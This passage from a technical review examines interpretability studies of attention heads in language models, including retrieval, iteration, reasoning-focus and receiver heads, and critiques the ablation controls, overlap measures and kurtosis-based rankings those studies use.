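Query-focused heads can also help find relevant passages that nobody has marked. Zhang's team ranked the passages of a long text by how much attention these heads gave them. On chat histories, the ten passages ranked highest by Llama-3.1-8B's query-focused heads included 91.8 percent of the relevant ones. The same method with all the model's heads found 85.3 percent, and the better of two standard search models found 79.2 percent. Selecting heads therefore helps, but attention averaged over all heads is already a fairly good guide to relevance in these tasks.

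For this ranking, the team repeated the measurement with "N/A" in place of the question and subtracted the result. This removes attention that a passage receives regardless of the question, either because of its position or because it contains an attention sink. Later work such as *DySCO* (2026) uses the query-focused heads, while *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) uses the original score to guide training.

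### Heads that change from token to token

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) question whether any fixed list of heads is adequate. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, they applied the two copying conditions at each token instead of averaging over many tests. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 of the 1,024 heads were copying at an average step, but 238 did so at least once. The active heads also changed quickly. The Jaccard overlap from one token to the next (the number of heads active at both tokens divided by the number active at either) was only 0.28.

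The overlap between a step's active heads and the 20 heads with the highest average scores was 0.35, and it fell to 0.12 when the team extended the fixed list to 100 heads. They conclude that even a longer list leaves most active heads out. But Jaccard overlap also falls when one set is much larger than the other. If all 13 active heads were on a list of 100, the overlap would still be only 13 divided by 100, or 0.13. The number of active heads on each list can be estimated from the averages:

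| Length of fixed list | Reported overlap | Highest possible overlap | Active heads on the list (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 8.6 of 13 |
| 50 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 11 of 13 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 12.4 of 13 |

The top 20 heads therefore do about two thirds of the copying at a typical step, and the top 100 do nearly all of it. At least 138 of the 238 heads are outside the top 100, but together they account for only about one copy in 20. The active heads change from token to token, but they mostly come from the group with the highest average scores.

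### A loss built into the selection

Lin's team then tested whether other heads could replace the ones active at a given step. At each token, they ran the model once to see which heads were copying, masked those heads, and ran the step again. This damaged performance on the needle test far more than masking a similar number of heads chosen from the fixed list or at random. When they masked 20 of the heads copying at each step, accuracy fell from 1.0 to 0, and they call these heads "irreplaceable".

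However, the heads were chosen because, at that step, they were attending to the token the model was about to write. An average step has only 13 such heads, so a limit of 20 usually covers all of them. Masking them removes the most direct routes from the needle to the answer, so a large loss would follow even if no head were special.

Suppose a model has 60 interchangeable retrieval heads. Each attends to the correct token at a random fifth of the steps, so about 12 are active at a time, and the model writes the correct token if at least one active head is left unmasked. Masking whichever heads are active at each step makes the model fail every time. Masking a fixed set of 12 leaves 48 heads, about 10 of them active at each step, so the model fails only when none of the 48 is active, which has a probability of 0.8 to the power of 48, or about 1 in 45,000. The two masks therefore have very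 different effects even though the heads are interchangeable.

Exact-match scoring magnifies the loss. The needle was a random 36-character identifier, and one wrong character counted as complete failure. If the identifier is 20 tokens long and the masked model has a 90 percent chance of getting each token right, it gets the whole identifier right only about 12 percent of the time. Lin's team also used a measure that gives partial credit, but the fall from 1.0 to 0 is in the exact-match score.

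After the active heads were masked, other heads began to attend to the correct token, including roughly five to seven from the fixed top 20, but accuracy still fell. This is some evidence that the newly active heads could not make up for the loss. It doesn't show that the masked heads were special, because the model might be unable to compensate for losing that many copying heads at once, whichever ones they were.

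### A fairer control

A fairer experiment would compare heads on the fixed list of 20 with heads outside it, choosing both from the heads that are copying the token at a given step so that the selection favors neither group. At a typical step in Llama-3.1-8B, eight or nine of these active heads are on the list and about four are not, so the experimenter could mask four from each group in separate runs. If masking the unlisted heads, which are rarely active, did as much damage as masking the listed ones, that would support Lin's claim that a fixed list misses something important.

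Another control would choose the heads without using the answer they affect. The experimenter could record which heads are active at each step with one identifier in the text, then replace it with a different identifier and mask the same heads at the same steps. Any loss in performance would then come from a stable role for those heads. If there were no loss, the original result would mostly reflect how the heads were selected.

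The comparison heads should also resemble the selected heads in other ways. *ObserverBench* (2026) matched each selected head with one from the same layer that had similar attention and output size, then tested both groups on 256 new prompts. The selected heads still mattered much more. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) likewise used separate inputs and heads from the same layers to test retrieval during reasoning. Kadir and Sonntag's results show that one random group is not enough for comparison. They measured how far they could steer a model's answer by redirecting the attention of 100 heads. Individual random groups from the same layers scored from −0.34 to 0.84, and none of the 12 groups of selected heads steered significantly better than the random groups.

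In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) applied several of these controls to the smallest GPT-2. The model had to complete a repeated list of four words. Huang picked the five most important heads on half of the examples, tested them on the other half, and compared them with 1,000 random groups of heads and 1,000 groups from the same layers. Instead of accuracy, Huang measured the log-probability of the correct word, which still changes when accuracy is close to 0 or 100 percent. Removing a selected head lowered this log-probability by an average of 0.41 nats, compared with 0.03 for random heads and 0.05 for heads from the same layers. No control group had as large an effect as the selected heads.

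But the five heads were not clearly specialized in copying. Removing them also hurt the model on arithmetic, and the extra damage to copying was not significantly larger than when random heads were removed (p = 0.078, and 0.27 in a larger repeat). So an ablation effect can replicate on new examples and exceed every control without showing that the heads are dedicated to the task. Huang also found that a common programming mistake, zeroing part of the output after the model has mixed all the heads together, led to the selection of five entirely different heads.

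One test in Lin's study largely avoids the selection problem. The team trained a small network to predict the active heads from the model's internal state. They then used the top five to decide which parts of a text the model could see while it answered questions that required several facts. With Llama-3.1-8B, this method had an F1 score (a measure of overlap with the correct answer) of 0.559, compared with 0.510 for a fixed set of five heads. With ten heads, the scores were 0.388 and 0.377, and random heads did about as well. The fixed set was better in Llama-3.2-3B, and the differences in three other models were small. Choosing heads at each step may help, but the advantage is much smaller than the masking results suggest.

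### What the label supports

There is good evidence that the model uses a needle's contents when a retrieval head attends to it. In the most specific test, Li's team left the heads intact and blocked only their attention from the question and answer to the needle. Accuracy fell from 100 to 20.6 percent for text and from 55 to 0 percent for images. The heads could still attend to everything else, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the drop.

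In all of these experiments, the researchers knew in advance which passage the model needed. The original score requires a needle, and the query-focused score requires passages marked as relevant. Nobody has marked the sentences of a reasoning trace in this way, and a head identified by the needle test may attend to a sentence in a trace for a reason other than retrieval.

A retrieval head may copy the wrong passage. Wu's team saw models give wrong answers while their retrieval heads were active but attending to irrelevant text. Fang and colleagues found that reasoning models also copy a lot of filler from their prompts, and retrieval heads presumably attend to that filler too. Their attention is therefore good evidence of where the model is copying from, but a separate test is needed to tell whether the final answer depends on that passage.

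## Heads that read earlier reasoning steps

Retrieval heads copy from a document in the prompt. A reasoning model also has to keep track of its own earlier steps, and several teams have looked for heads that help it do this. The most complete explanation comes from a model with only two heads.

### Iteration heads

Many calculations keep a running result and update it with one input at a time. If $x_t$ is the input at step t and $s_t$ is the result after that step, then

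$$s_t = F(s_{t-1}, x_t)$$

In the parity problem, the model has to determine whether a sequence of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. The result starts at 0, flips at each 1 and stays the same at each 0. A transformer that answers immediately has to fit the whole calculation into its layers. If it writes down each intermediate result, it needs to do only one update per token.

Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024), in *Iteration Head*, trained transformers with two layers and one head per layer on problems of this kind. Each text listed up to 32 inputs, followed by an end-of-input marker and then the running results. The trained models produced each result in four steps:

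1. The head in layer 1 attends to the marker and copies its position.
2. The MLP in layer 1 subtracts the marker's position from the current position and adds 1, which gives the number of the next input.
3. The head in layer 2 attends to that input and copies its value.
4. The MLP in layer 2 combines the input with the previous result and outputs the new result.

For the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1, with the marker at position 5, the calculation is:

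| Current position | Previous result | Input to fetch | Its value | New result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 − 5 + 1 = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 − 5 + 1 = 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 7 − 5 + 1 = 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 8 − 5 + 1 = 4 | 1 | 1 |

The previous result is the token the model has just written, so it is already in the residual stream at the current position and no head has to fetch it. (At position 5, the marker stands for a result of 0.) The heads in the original circuit attend to the marker and the inputs, although *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes iteration heads as attending to the model's earlier output to carry results forward.

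The layer-1 head produces a vertical stripe at the marker, and the layer-2 head produces an offset diagonal. Both patterns barely changed with the inputs. Accuracy remained perfect when the team blocked all other attention, but fell almost to chance when they removed either head's attention to its target. The model therefore needs the stripe, even though the marker, like the separator in the tagging example, supplies only a position and contains no information about the inputs or the results.

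The two heads do the same job whatever F is. After training a model to copy its input, the team retrained only the second MLP on parity, and the model reached 100 percent accuracy in fewer than 20 passes through the data. Another model, trained for 200 passes on a different arithmetic task and then on parity, solved parity in fewer than 300 passes in total, compared with about 1,000 for training on parity alone.

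Other circuits can solve the same problems. In models with shorter vectors, the layer-2 head sometimes attended only to every other input. The team suggests that the layer-1 head had already copied each input to the next position, so one position held two inputs. If so, the attention map would point to the wrong token half the time. Single-layer models also learned to write correct parity traces, and must have done so without this circuit.

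### Fetching the next item while counting

*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* describes a similar process in two pretrained models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. The researchers hid up to ten records, such as "Seoul received a score of 86", in essays about 10,000 tokens long and asked the models how many records there were. When the models answered without reasoning first, certain heads spread their attention over most of the records at once. When the models did reason first, they listed the records one by one, and certain heads attended to the next record just before the model named it.

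The researchers scored each head by the attention it gave to that record:

$$T_h(q_k, S_k) = \sum_{s \in S_k} A_h(q_k, s)$$

Here q is the token just before the model names record k, and S is the set of record k's tokens in the essay. Like the query-focused score, this score doesn't require exact copying. A high score is also unlikely to come from matching repeated words, because the model has not yet written any of the next record's own words. At three successive steps, one Qwen head gave the next record 92, 89 and 90 percent of the attention it gave to all the records.

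They chose the highest-scoring heads on one set of passages and switched them off on ten others, from just before a chosen item until the end of the output. For comparison, they switched off random heads from the same layers. The table shows how much the failure rate rose, in percentage points.

| Model | Heads removed | Next item: targeted heads | Next item: random heads | Final count: targeted heads | Final count: random heads |
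|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 128 of 1,152 | 60 | 10 | 100 | 36.7 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 6 of 56 | 80 | 6.7 | 100 | 56.7 |

The 56 heads in Gemma are those that can attend to the whole text. The next-item results are better evidence than the final count, which also reflects general damage because the heads stay off for the rest of the trace. The final count was often wrong even when random heads were turned off. Each figure for the targeted heads comes from only ten passages.

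The attention score identified an important group of heads, but it poorly predicted how much each head mattered. Qwen still produced the correct next item in at least nine of ten cases with the 64 highest-scoring heads removed, and dropped to four of ten only with 128 removed. Gemma was correct in one case in ten after the removal of a single head. Some of Qwen's later heads attended more to the next record after other heads were removed, which suggests that they acted as backups, though the researchers did not test this.

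They also tested how the model determines which record comes next. In traces without item numbers, they copied the residual stream from one item into the item before it, for example from the sixth into the fifth. The model then usually skipped a record, naming the seventh instead of the sixth. Qwen skipped a record in 24 of 30 trials and Gemma in 21 of 30, compared with 0 and 2 when they replaced an item's state with itself. The item just written therefore helps determine what the model fetches next, much as the previous result does in the parity circuit. But the copied state also contains the record, so the model may be looking for the record that follows Seoul rather than for number seven.

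When giving the final count, the models depended on the trace and no longer on the essay. The researchers kept the written trace and blanked parts of each model's internal representation of the text. Blanking the records in the essay left accuracy unchanged, at 97 percent in Qwen and 70 percent in Gemma. Blanking the trace reduced accuracy to 1 percent in Qwen and 15 percent in Gemma.

### Reasoning-Focus Heads

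Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *From Reasoning to Answer*, studied what heads attend to when a model writes its answer after finishing its trace. They used three distilled versions of DeepSeek R1, smaller models trained on R1's output, with 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters. For each head, they measured how much attention the answer's tokens gave to the trace on 100 competition mathematics problems from MATH-500. They called the ten highest-scoring heads in each model Reasoning-Focus Heads. These heads were mostly in the middle layers. They were in layers 8 to 16 of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 14 to 22 of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 12 to 20 of the smallest model, also a Qwen.

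This measure favors heads that spread their attention widely, because the trace is usually the longest part of the text. If the trace makes up 85 percent of the tokens, a head that attends evenly to everything gives it 85 percent of its attention. The team noticed this problem in some early layers. For example, head 22 in layer 0 of the Llama model scored highly, but it attended almost evenly to tokens such as prepositions and punctuation. The middle-layer heads had more structured attention patterns.

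In those heads, attention usually moved forward through the trace as the model wrote its answer, which produced a diagonal line in the attention map. The lines often ended near "wait" or "alternatively", which tend to come after a solution, when the model starts to check it or try another method. Sometimes several parallel lines ran between such words, and the team concluded that the heads were following more than one solution. These observations come from one head per model on a few problems. Reasoning traces contain many such words, and the team did not measure how many lines would end near one by chance.

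A final answer often restates the solution in its original order, so any head that copies from the trace could produce the same diagonal attention pattern. Zhang and colleagues found little overlap between the ten strongest Reasoning-Focus Heads and the ten strongest induction or retrieval heads, which is some evidence against this explanation. But a head can do some copying without ranking in the top ten.

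In all three models, the answer tokens still attended noticeably to the beginning-of-sequence token, so distillation had not removed the attention sinks. They attended very little to the markers that open and close the trace, and there was no sign that the answer relied on those markers for a summary of the reasoning.

The team suggests using Reasoning-Focus Heads to find the source of errors. In one problem, the smallest model should have reached 6r² − 4r − 24 but lost the −24 when it combined like terms into 0r³ + 6r² − 4r. It later wrote "But 0r^3 is just 0, so we can ignore that" and then "C is 0", where C was the constant term. Just before "C is 0", one head attended strongly to the earlier sentence, and the team concluded that the model had confused the r³ term with the constant. However, "C is 0" follows from the combined expression, which already lacked the −24, whatever the head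 attended to. The two statements also share the words "is" and "0", so word matching could explain the link between them.

The paper's causal evidence comes from activation patching on short questions such as "Considering sides of pentagon, which is correct: 5 or 6?" The team paired each question with one that had the other answer, in this case a question about a hexagon. They copied the residual stream from one run into the other at the point where the trace stated its conclusion. On a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the answer flipped completely, this moved the answer by up to about 0.5. The effect faded in the middle layers. Patching the last tokens before the answer began to have an effect in about the same layers, as we would expect if attention heads there moved the result from the trace to the answer.

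These layers roughly match those of the Reasoning-Focus Heads, but the team did not switch those heads off, so other heads in the same layers may have moved the information. The experiment also concerns only the conclusion of the trace, and a model could copy its answer from there without using any earlier steps.

### Heads that appear in post-training

In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) investigated which heads become important when a model learns to reason. For each connection between two components, they estimated how much the model's output would change if the connection carried the value it had on a different prompt. The estimate uses gradients, so it doesn't require a separate experiment for each connection. The most important connections form a circuit. The team called a head emergent if it was in the trained model's circuit but not the original model's.

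Distillation added many heads, mostly in the early and middle layers, while about two thirds of the original circuit's heads stayed in use. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written solutions, also added many heads to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, mainly in the middle and late layers. About half of these heads appeared in the first 100 training steps, and most remained until the end.

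Reinforcement learning, by contrast, added only a few heads in the same model, and their number rose and fell with the reward. The method was GRPO, which reinforces answers that score better than the model's other attempts at the same problem. But in a Llama model with a billion parameters, reinforcement learning recruited many heads later in training. Qwen3-8B, which can answer with or without a trace, had no heads that it used only when writing one, and it used more heads without a trace than with one.

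These results may partly reflect writing style. The team found the circuits by contrasting typical openings from the two kinds of model, such as "Okay, so I have this problem" and "To determine the molecular", so a head that helps the model open in a conversational tone would also count as emergent.

To check whether the heads matter for reasoning, the team switched off about five to ten of them at a time in two distilled models. They compared emergent heads with heads found only in the original model's circuit and with heads from a circuit for TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two sets of competition mathematics problems and on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

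| Model | Heads removed | AIME 2024 | AMC | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | None | 30.0 | 66.2 | 18.6 |
| | Emergent | 26.6 | 59.0 | 17.1 |
| | Original model only | 30.0 | 53.0 | 12.1 |
| | TriviaQA | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 billion parameters | None | 40.0 | 81.9 | 35.3 |
| | Emergent | 53.3 | 78.3 | 35.8 |
| | Original model only | 53.3 | 83.1 | 37.3 |
| | TriviaQA | 50.0 | 79.5 | 34.3 |

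Park and colleagues report that removing emergent heads consistently hurt performance, but it did so only in the smaller model. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the drop from 30.0 to 26.6 percent amounts to one problem. Removing the original model's heads lowered scores more on AMC and GPQA, and removing the TriviaQA heads left the smaller model unable to solve anything. In the larger model, removing emergent heads raised the AIME score by four problems. These results do not show that the emergent heads in distilled models specialize in reasoning.

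The evidence is stronger for supervised fine-tuning, where removing about ten emergent heads brought most scores close to zero. But a small model can also collapse when it loses heads with no special connection to reasoning, as the TriviaQA heads show.

### Patching during deduction

In *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) measured how individual heads affect particular choices within a trace. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and phi-4. Each problem gave facts, such as "O is true", and rules, such as "If O then U". After seeing worked examples, the model wrote a formal trace in which every step named the facts it used, the rule it applied and the conclusion. The models were uncertain mostly when choosing which fact to use, whether to add another fact, and which rule to apply.

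For each choice, the team created pairs of prompts that differed in a relevant fact or rule. In one pair, "If O then U" became "If P then U", so the model could no longer apply that rule to O and had to choose another. The team ran the changed prompt with one head's output replaced by its output from the original prompt, and measured how much this raised the probability of the original choice.

Nguyen and colleagues use the term "reading heads" for heads that had an effect when restored at the changed text. These were mainly in the earlier layers. A reading head may just help encode a fact or rule where it appears, rather than look back at it from a later step. Other heads, mostly in later layers, had an effect when restored at the token just before the choice, and the team calls these decision heads. Restoring a single decision head raised the probability of the right rule by more than 30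 percentage points in Llama and by more than 12 in the Qwen models.

The team then removed the top heads for all three choices, about 3 percent of each model's heads. The share of correct reasoning steps fell almost to zero in all four models, from about 65 percent in Qwen3-8B and 50 percent in Llama. Removing the same number of random heads did much less damage. The random heads came from the whole model rather than the same layers, so this comparison is weaker than the one in the counting study.

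Performance also fell on two standard logic tests. With these heads removed, phi-4 scored 44.6 percent on a test with two possible answers and 29.2 percent on one with three, no better than guessing. It still wrote traces in the right format, but the reasoning in them was wrong. Removing these heads also lowered the models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, more than removing random heads did, so the heads are not used only for deduction.

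Models can also look facts up again without a written trace. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) had four models answer logic problems immediately. The tokens that stated the facts still affected the answer in the middle layers, where the team also found heads that look up facts. Some heads that seem to support a trace may therefore do the same work without one.

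### Sequential patching on word problems

A trace may also depend on many heads that each contribute very little. Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, tested Qwen2.5-0.5B, an ordinary language model, on 32 arithmetic word problems. The model wrote out its steps because the prompt contained a worked example. The team recorded each head's output at every token of the trace, then pasted these outputs, one at a time, into a run without a trace, just after the words "The answer is".

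No single head changed the answer much, so the team grouped the trace's tokens by part of speech, selected the three most effective heads for each group, and patched all of them together. This moved the model's predictions closer to those it made after writing a trace. Random values did not reproduce this effect, and outputs from another problem's trace had a weaker one. What the heads supplied was therefore only partly specific to the problem.

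Removing the selected heads while the model wrote its trace reduced accuracy from 65.6 percent to zero, while removing random heads reduced it to 37.5 percent. As a stricter control, Dura and colleagues selected heads by the same procedure but with random values in place of the recorded outputs, which finds heads that the model is sensitive to in general. Removing those heads reduced accuracy to 12.5 percent, a difference of only four of the 32 problems from the result for the heads selected with real outputs. Removing the heads selected with real outputs also reduced accuracy on plain equations from 34.4 to 9.4 percent, so these heads evidently support arithmetic or the writing of numbers as well as the use of a trace.

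### Choosing heads by attention or by effect

In the counting study and the work on Reasoning-Focus Heads, researchers chose heads based on where the heads attend. Attention shows which text a head may be drawing on, but not whether the head matters. Researchers in the patching studies chose heads by how the output changes, which identifies heads that matter but not what they read. The teams that studied small circuits and counting avoided part of this problem by choosing heads for their attention and then intervening on them.

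It is not clear how well choosing heads by attention pattern agrees with choosing them by effect. Comparing Reasoning-Focus Heads with induction or retrieval heads doesn't test this, because all three lists come from attention patterns. The small overlap between induction heads, chosen by attention, and function-vector heads, chosen by effect, is more relevant. But the scores used to choose those heads measure different abilities, and the experiments used short prompts instead of reasoning traces.

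Zhang and colleagues and Park and colleagues both studied the distilled Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, so researchers could compare their lists of heads directly. The heads that appeared with distillation were mostly in early and middle layers, while the Reasoning-Focus Heads in the smaller model were in layers 12 to 20 of 28. This suggests that the lists differ, but the teams measured heads at different points, one at the start of the trace and the other while the model wrote its answer.

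Qwen3-8B would allow a better test, since both the counting study and Nguyen and colleagues used it. An experimenter could score every head by attention and by patching, at the same tokens of the same traces. Two random lists of 58 heads, about 5 percent of the model's total, would share about three on average. The expected overlap is larger if both lists favor the same layers, so the random heads used for comparison should come from those layers.

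## Receiver heads: many later sentences attending to a few earlier ones

A receiver head is an attention head whose long-range attention falls mostly on a few sentences of a reasoning trace. Each of those sentences appears as a vertical stripe in the head's attention map. Bogdan and colleagues introduced the term and called the sentences that receive this attention "broadcasting" sentences. They suspected that an important sentence influences later ones by receiving attention from them, and that a small number of heads might be responsible.

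Researchers identify receiver heads from attention weights alone. Unlike with retrieval heads, they don't need to know which passage is relevant, and the head doesn't have to copy anything. A head can qualify even if the value vectors at the sentence it attends to are close to zero, so despite the names, a receiver head may receive little information from a broadcasting sentence. Broadcasting sentences therefore differ from the broadcast sinks that Fesser and colleagues described, which send a substantial vector by definition.

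### From token weights to a ranking of heads

The procedure reduces each head's attention weights to a single number:

1. Split the trace into sentences, and average the attention weights between each pair of sentences. If the later sentence has 20 tokens and the earlier one has 10, the entry for that pair is the mean of 200 weights.
2. For each sentence, average the attention it receives from all sentences at least four later. This is its vertical attention score.
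3. Compute the kurtosis of the list of scores. It is high when a few scores lie far above the rest.
4. Do the same for every trace, average the kurtosis values, and rank the model's heads by the result.

In formulas, for a trace of n sentences in which S is the set of tokens in a sentence:

$$\bar{A}_{i,j} = \frac{1}{|S_i|\,|S_j|}\sum_{p \in S_i}\sum_{q \in S_j} A_{p,q} \qquad v_j = \underset{i \ge j+4}{\mathrm{mean}}\; \bar{A}_{i,j} \qquad \kappa = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_j (v_j - \bar{v})^4}{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_j (v_j - \bar{v})^2\right)^2}$$

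The gap in step 2 removes the strong attention that almost every sentence gets from the ones just after it. (An appendix to the paper describes leaving out the nearest four sentences, which would start the count at five.)

This gives a ranking with no natural cutoff. Bogdan and colleagues used the 16 highest-ranked heads, less than 1 percent of the model's 1,920, for most of their analyses and the top 32 or 64 for others. They then scored each sentence by its average vertical attention across the chosen heads. High-scoring sentences count as broadcasting.

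### What kurtosis measures

Kurtosis raises each deviation from the mean to the fourth power, so a few extreme values dominate it. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. Suppose a fraction p of the sentences share a head's attention equally and the rest get none. The formula then simplifies to

$$\kappa = \frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 3$$

For a trace of 100 sentences, this gives:

| Sentences that share the attention equally | Kurtosis |
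|---|---|
| 1 | 98.0 |
| 2 | 48.0 |
| 5 | 18.1 |
| 10 | 8.1 |
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 8.1 |

The last row shows that kurtosis doesn't distinguish high outliers from low ones. A head that ignores ten sentences and attends equally to the other 90 gets the same value as a head that attends only to ten. Heads of the first kind are probably rare, because an attention score can rise far above the average but can't fall below zero.

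Kurtosis also doesn't depend on the total amount of attention, since multiplying all the scores by the same number leaves it unchanged. A head might always give 99 percent of its attention to the first token of the prompt, which lies outside the trace, and the remaining 1 percent to sentence 20. Its kurtosis would be about 98, the same as if sentence 20 received all of the head's attention. A head that gives the trace almost no attention can therefore rank near the top.

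The value also doesn't depend on which sentences receive the attention. A head that always attends to the opening sentence gets the same value as one that attends to a different turning point in every trace.

Longer traces allow higher kurtosis. When one sentence in a trace of n sentences gets all the attention, kurtosis is about n − 2, so it can reach about 48 in a trace of 50 sentences and 142 in one of 144. Kurtosis values are therefore not directly comparable between models that write traces of different lengths.

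### How consistent the heads are

Most of what we know about receiver heads comes from the 20 traces by R1-Distill-Qwen-14B described earlier. Bogdan and colleagues tested the model on 1,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, and kept ten that it solved between 25 and 75 percent of the time. They used one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem.

To test whether the same heads concentrate their attention from one problem to the next, the team computed every head's kurtosis separately for each half of the ten problems. The two sets of values had a correlation of 0.67. Averages over all ten problems should be more reliable, and the standard correction for this raises the estimate to about 0.80. Concentrated attention is therefore a fairly stable property of a head, but the correlation doesn't show what causes it, since a head that always concentrated on line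 breaks would be just as consistent.

The top 16 heads also tend to attend to the same sentences. Their vertical attention scores across sentences had an average correlation of 0.60 between pairs of heads, compared with 0.45 for randomly selected heads. Much of the agreement must therefore come from something that attracts attention from heads in general, such as a sentence's position, punctuation or content. A few very large scores can also dominate a correlation, so the 0.60 could mostly reflect agreement about one or two sentences per trace.

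### The base-16 example

The team's main example is a trace in which the model works out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 5 × 4 = 20, but 6 is 0110 in binary, and we don't write a number's leading zero.

With sentences numbered from 0, the model reaches an answer of 20 in sentence 8 and decides to check it in sentence 12. In sentence 13 it proposes converting the number to decimal, which gives 419,430 in sentence 32. That lies between 2¹⁸ = 262,144 and 2¹⁹ = 524,288, so the model concludes in sentence 41 that the number has 19 binary digits. It notices the conflict with its earlier answer, repeats the calculation and gets the same result. In sentence 66 it suggests that the difference comes from leading zeros, but it alternates between the two answers for a few more sentences before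 settling on 19.

Six of the sentences that received high attention from receiver heads were:

| Sentence | Text or content | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | "Let me compute each term" | Planning |
| 34 | Gives the formula for the number of binary digits | Fact retrieval |
| 42 | Recalls that the earlier answer was 20 | Uncertainty |
| 46 | "Wait, let me check my calculations again." | Self-checking |
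| 59 | "That seems correct." | Consolidating results |
| 64 | Returns to the argument for 20 | Uncertainty |

In these six sentences, the model starts a calculation, notices a problem or confirms a result, but none of them contains any arithmetic. Bogdan and colleagues used the pattern to divide the trace into stages, such as computing the decimal value and checking it.

The stages make sense to a reader, but the later reasoning doesn't necessarily depend on the sentences that start them. Sentence 13 had the highest counterfactual importance, and it is not among these six. The paper lists five alternatives that the model produced at that point, and only the two that proposed converting the whole number led to the right answer.

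The team also used attention suppression to find out which sentences affected which. Sentence 12, the decision to check, affected sentences 43 and 66, where the model states the conflicting result and explains it. Sentence 43 affected sentence 65, which asks why the answers differ. Sentence 32, the decimal value, affected sentences 46 and 59, where the model decides to check its work and confirms it.

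The authors point out that many of the sentences in these links also received high attention from receiver heads. But of the six sentences in the table, only 46 and 59 appear in the links, and each is the later sentence in its link. If attention marks the sentences that later ones draw on, we would expect it to fall on 12, 32 and 43. The table does include sentence 42, which is next to 43. This comparison is rough because the table lists only examples.

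Formatting could also explain the pattern. Sentences that begin with "wait" often start a new paragraph, and a line break can be an attention sink whatever the next sentence contains.

### Which kinds of sentence receive the attention

The pattern in the example also holds on average across the 20 traces. The researchers had GPT-4o sort every sentence into one of eight types by function. Computation was the most common, at 32.7 percent of sentences, followed by fact retrieval at 20.1 percent, planning at 15.5 percent and uncertainty, which includes backtracking, at 14.0 percent. Through the top 16 heads, sentences used for planning, expressing uncertainty or checking earlier work received the most attention, while computation sentences received very little.

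Bogdan and colleagues take this as a sign that traces are organized around high-level sentences that initiate computations, although a sentence's score correlates only weakly with its measured effect on later sentences. The same three types scored highest when the team repeated the analysis with R1-Distill-Llama-8B on the same ten problems. Each scored significantly higher than both fact retrieval and computation (p ≤ 0.01 in all six comparisons), but the differences looked smaller than in the Qwen model. The team averaged over 64 heads for Llama instead of 16 because that made the differences more pronounced. This choice may exaggerate the differences, though they report that it did not change which types scored highest.

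Some of the gap between planning and computation comes from how the score is calculated. In the base-16 trace, sentences 29 to 32 add up the terms one at a time, and each sentence needs the sum from the one before. The score excludes pairs of sentences this close together, so it doesn't count this reliance on earlier sums.

The score also averages over all later sentences. If one of 100 later sentences gives a result 50 percent of its attention and the rest give it none, the result scores 0.5 percent, the same as a sentence that gets 0.5 percent from each of the 100. An intermediate result that the model uses only once, much later, therefore won't stand out, even if the answer depends on it.

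Sentence length also affects the score, because step 1 averages attention over the tokens of the attended sentence instead of adding it up. If a head gives 20 percent of its attention to a sentence's final period and none to the other tokens, the sentence averages 4 percent if it has five tokens and 0.5 percent if it has 40. The score therefore favors short remarks such as "That seems correct." over long equations, and the procedure doesn't correct for this. Adding up the weights would favor long sentences instead, because a head that spreads its attention evenly gives them a larger total. Researchers could compute both versions and check whether planning sentences rank above computation sentences in each.

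### Position in the trace

A sentence's score also depends on where it stands, for two reasons that the authors describe in an appendix.

One is dilution. More sentences compete for a token's attention as the trace gets longer. In the paper's illustration, there might be only two broadcasting sentences by sentence 20, each getting half of the attention from the next few sentences. By sentence 100 there might be ten, each getting a tenth. Dilution lowers the scores of late sentences because they never have a period with few competitors, as early sentences do.

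The other is proximity, which raises them. Sentences attend more to recent text, and everything that follows a late sentence is fairly close to it. In a trace of 120 sentences, later sentences are at most 20 away from sentence 100 but up to 100 away from sentence 20.

Two simple cases, in which attention does not depend on what the sentences say, show how large these effects can be. If a head attends equally to all sentences so far, sentence 20 in this trace scores about 1.7 percent and sentence 100 about 0.9 percent. If attention is instead inversely proportional to distance, sentence 100 scores three times as high as sentence 20.

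Position can also raise a head's kurtosis. In the second case, the last few scored sentences have scores far above the rest because only nearby sentences remain to attend to them. The head's kurtosis is about 7, nearly the same as if ten sentences out of 100 had shared all its attention. The score of the sixth sentence from the end depends on just one or two later sentences, so scores near the end are also noisy, and some will be extreme by chance.

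Bogdan and colleagues see no reason why dilution and proximity should cancel out. Their only correction is the four-sentence gap, which they acknowledge does not fully remove the proximity effect. They report that exploratory analyses gave no sign that position invalidates any of their findings, but they do not present those analyses. They list position as a confound in the paper's limitations.

Sentence types are not spread evenly along a trace. Self-checking sentences, for example, tend to come in the second half, where proximity raises their scores and dilution lowers them. A fairer comparison would match each planning or checking sentence with a computation sentence of similar length at about the same position.

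### Comparison with models not trained to reason

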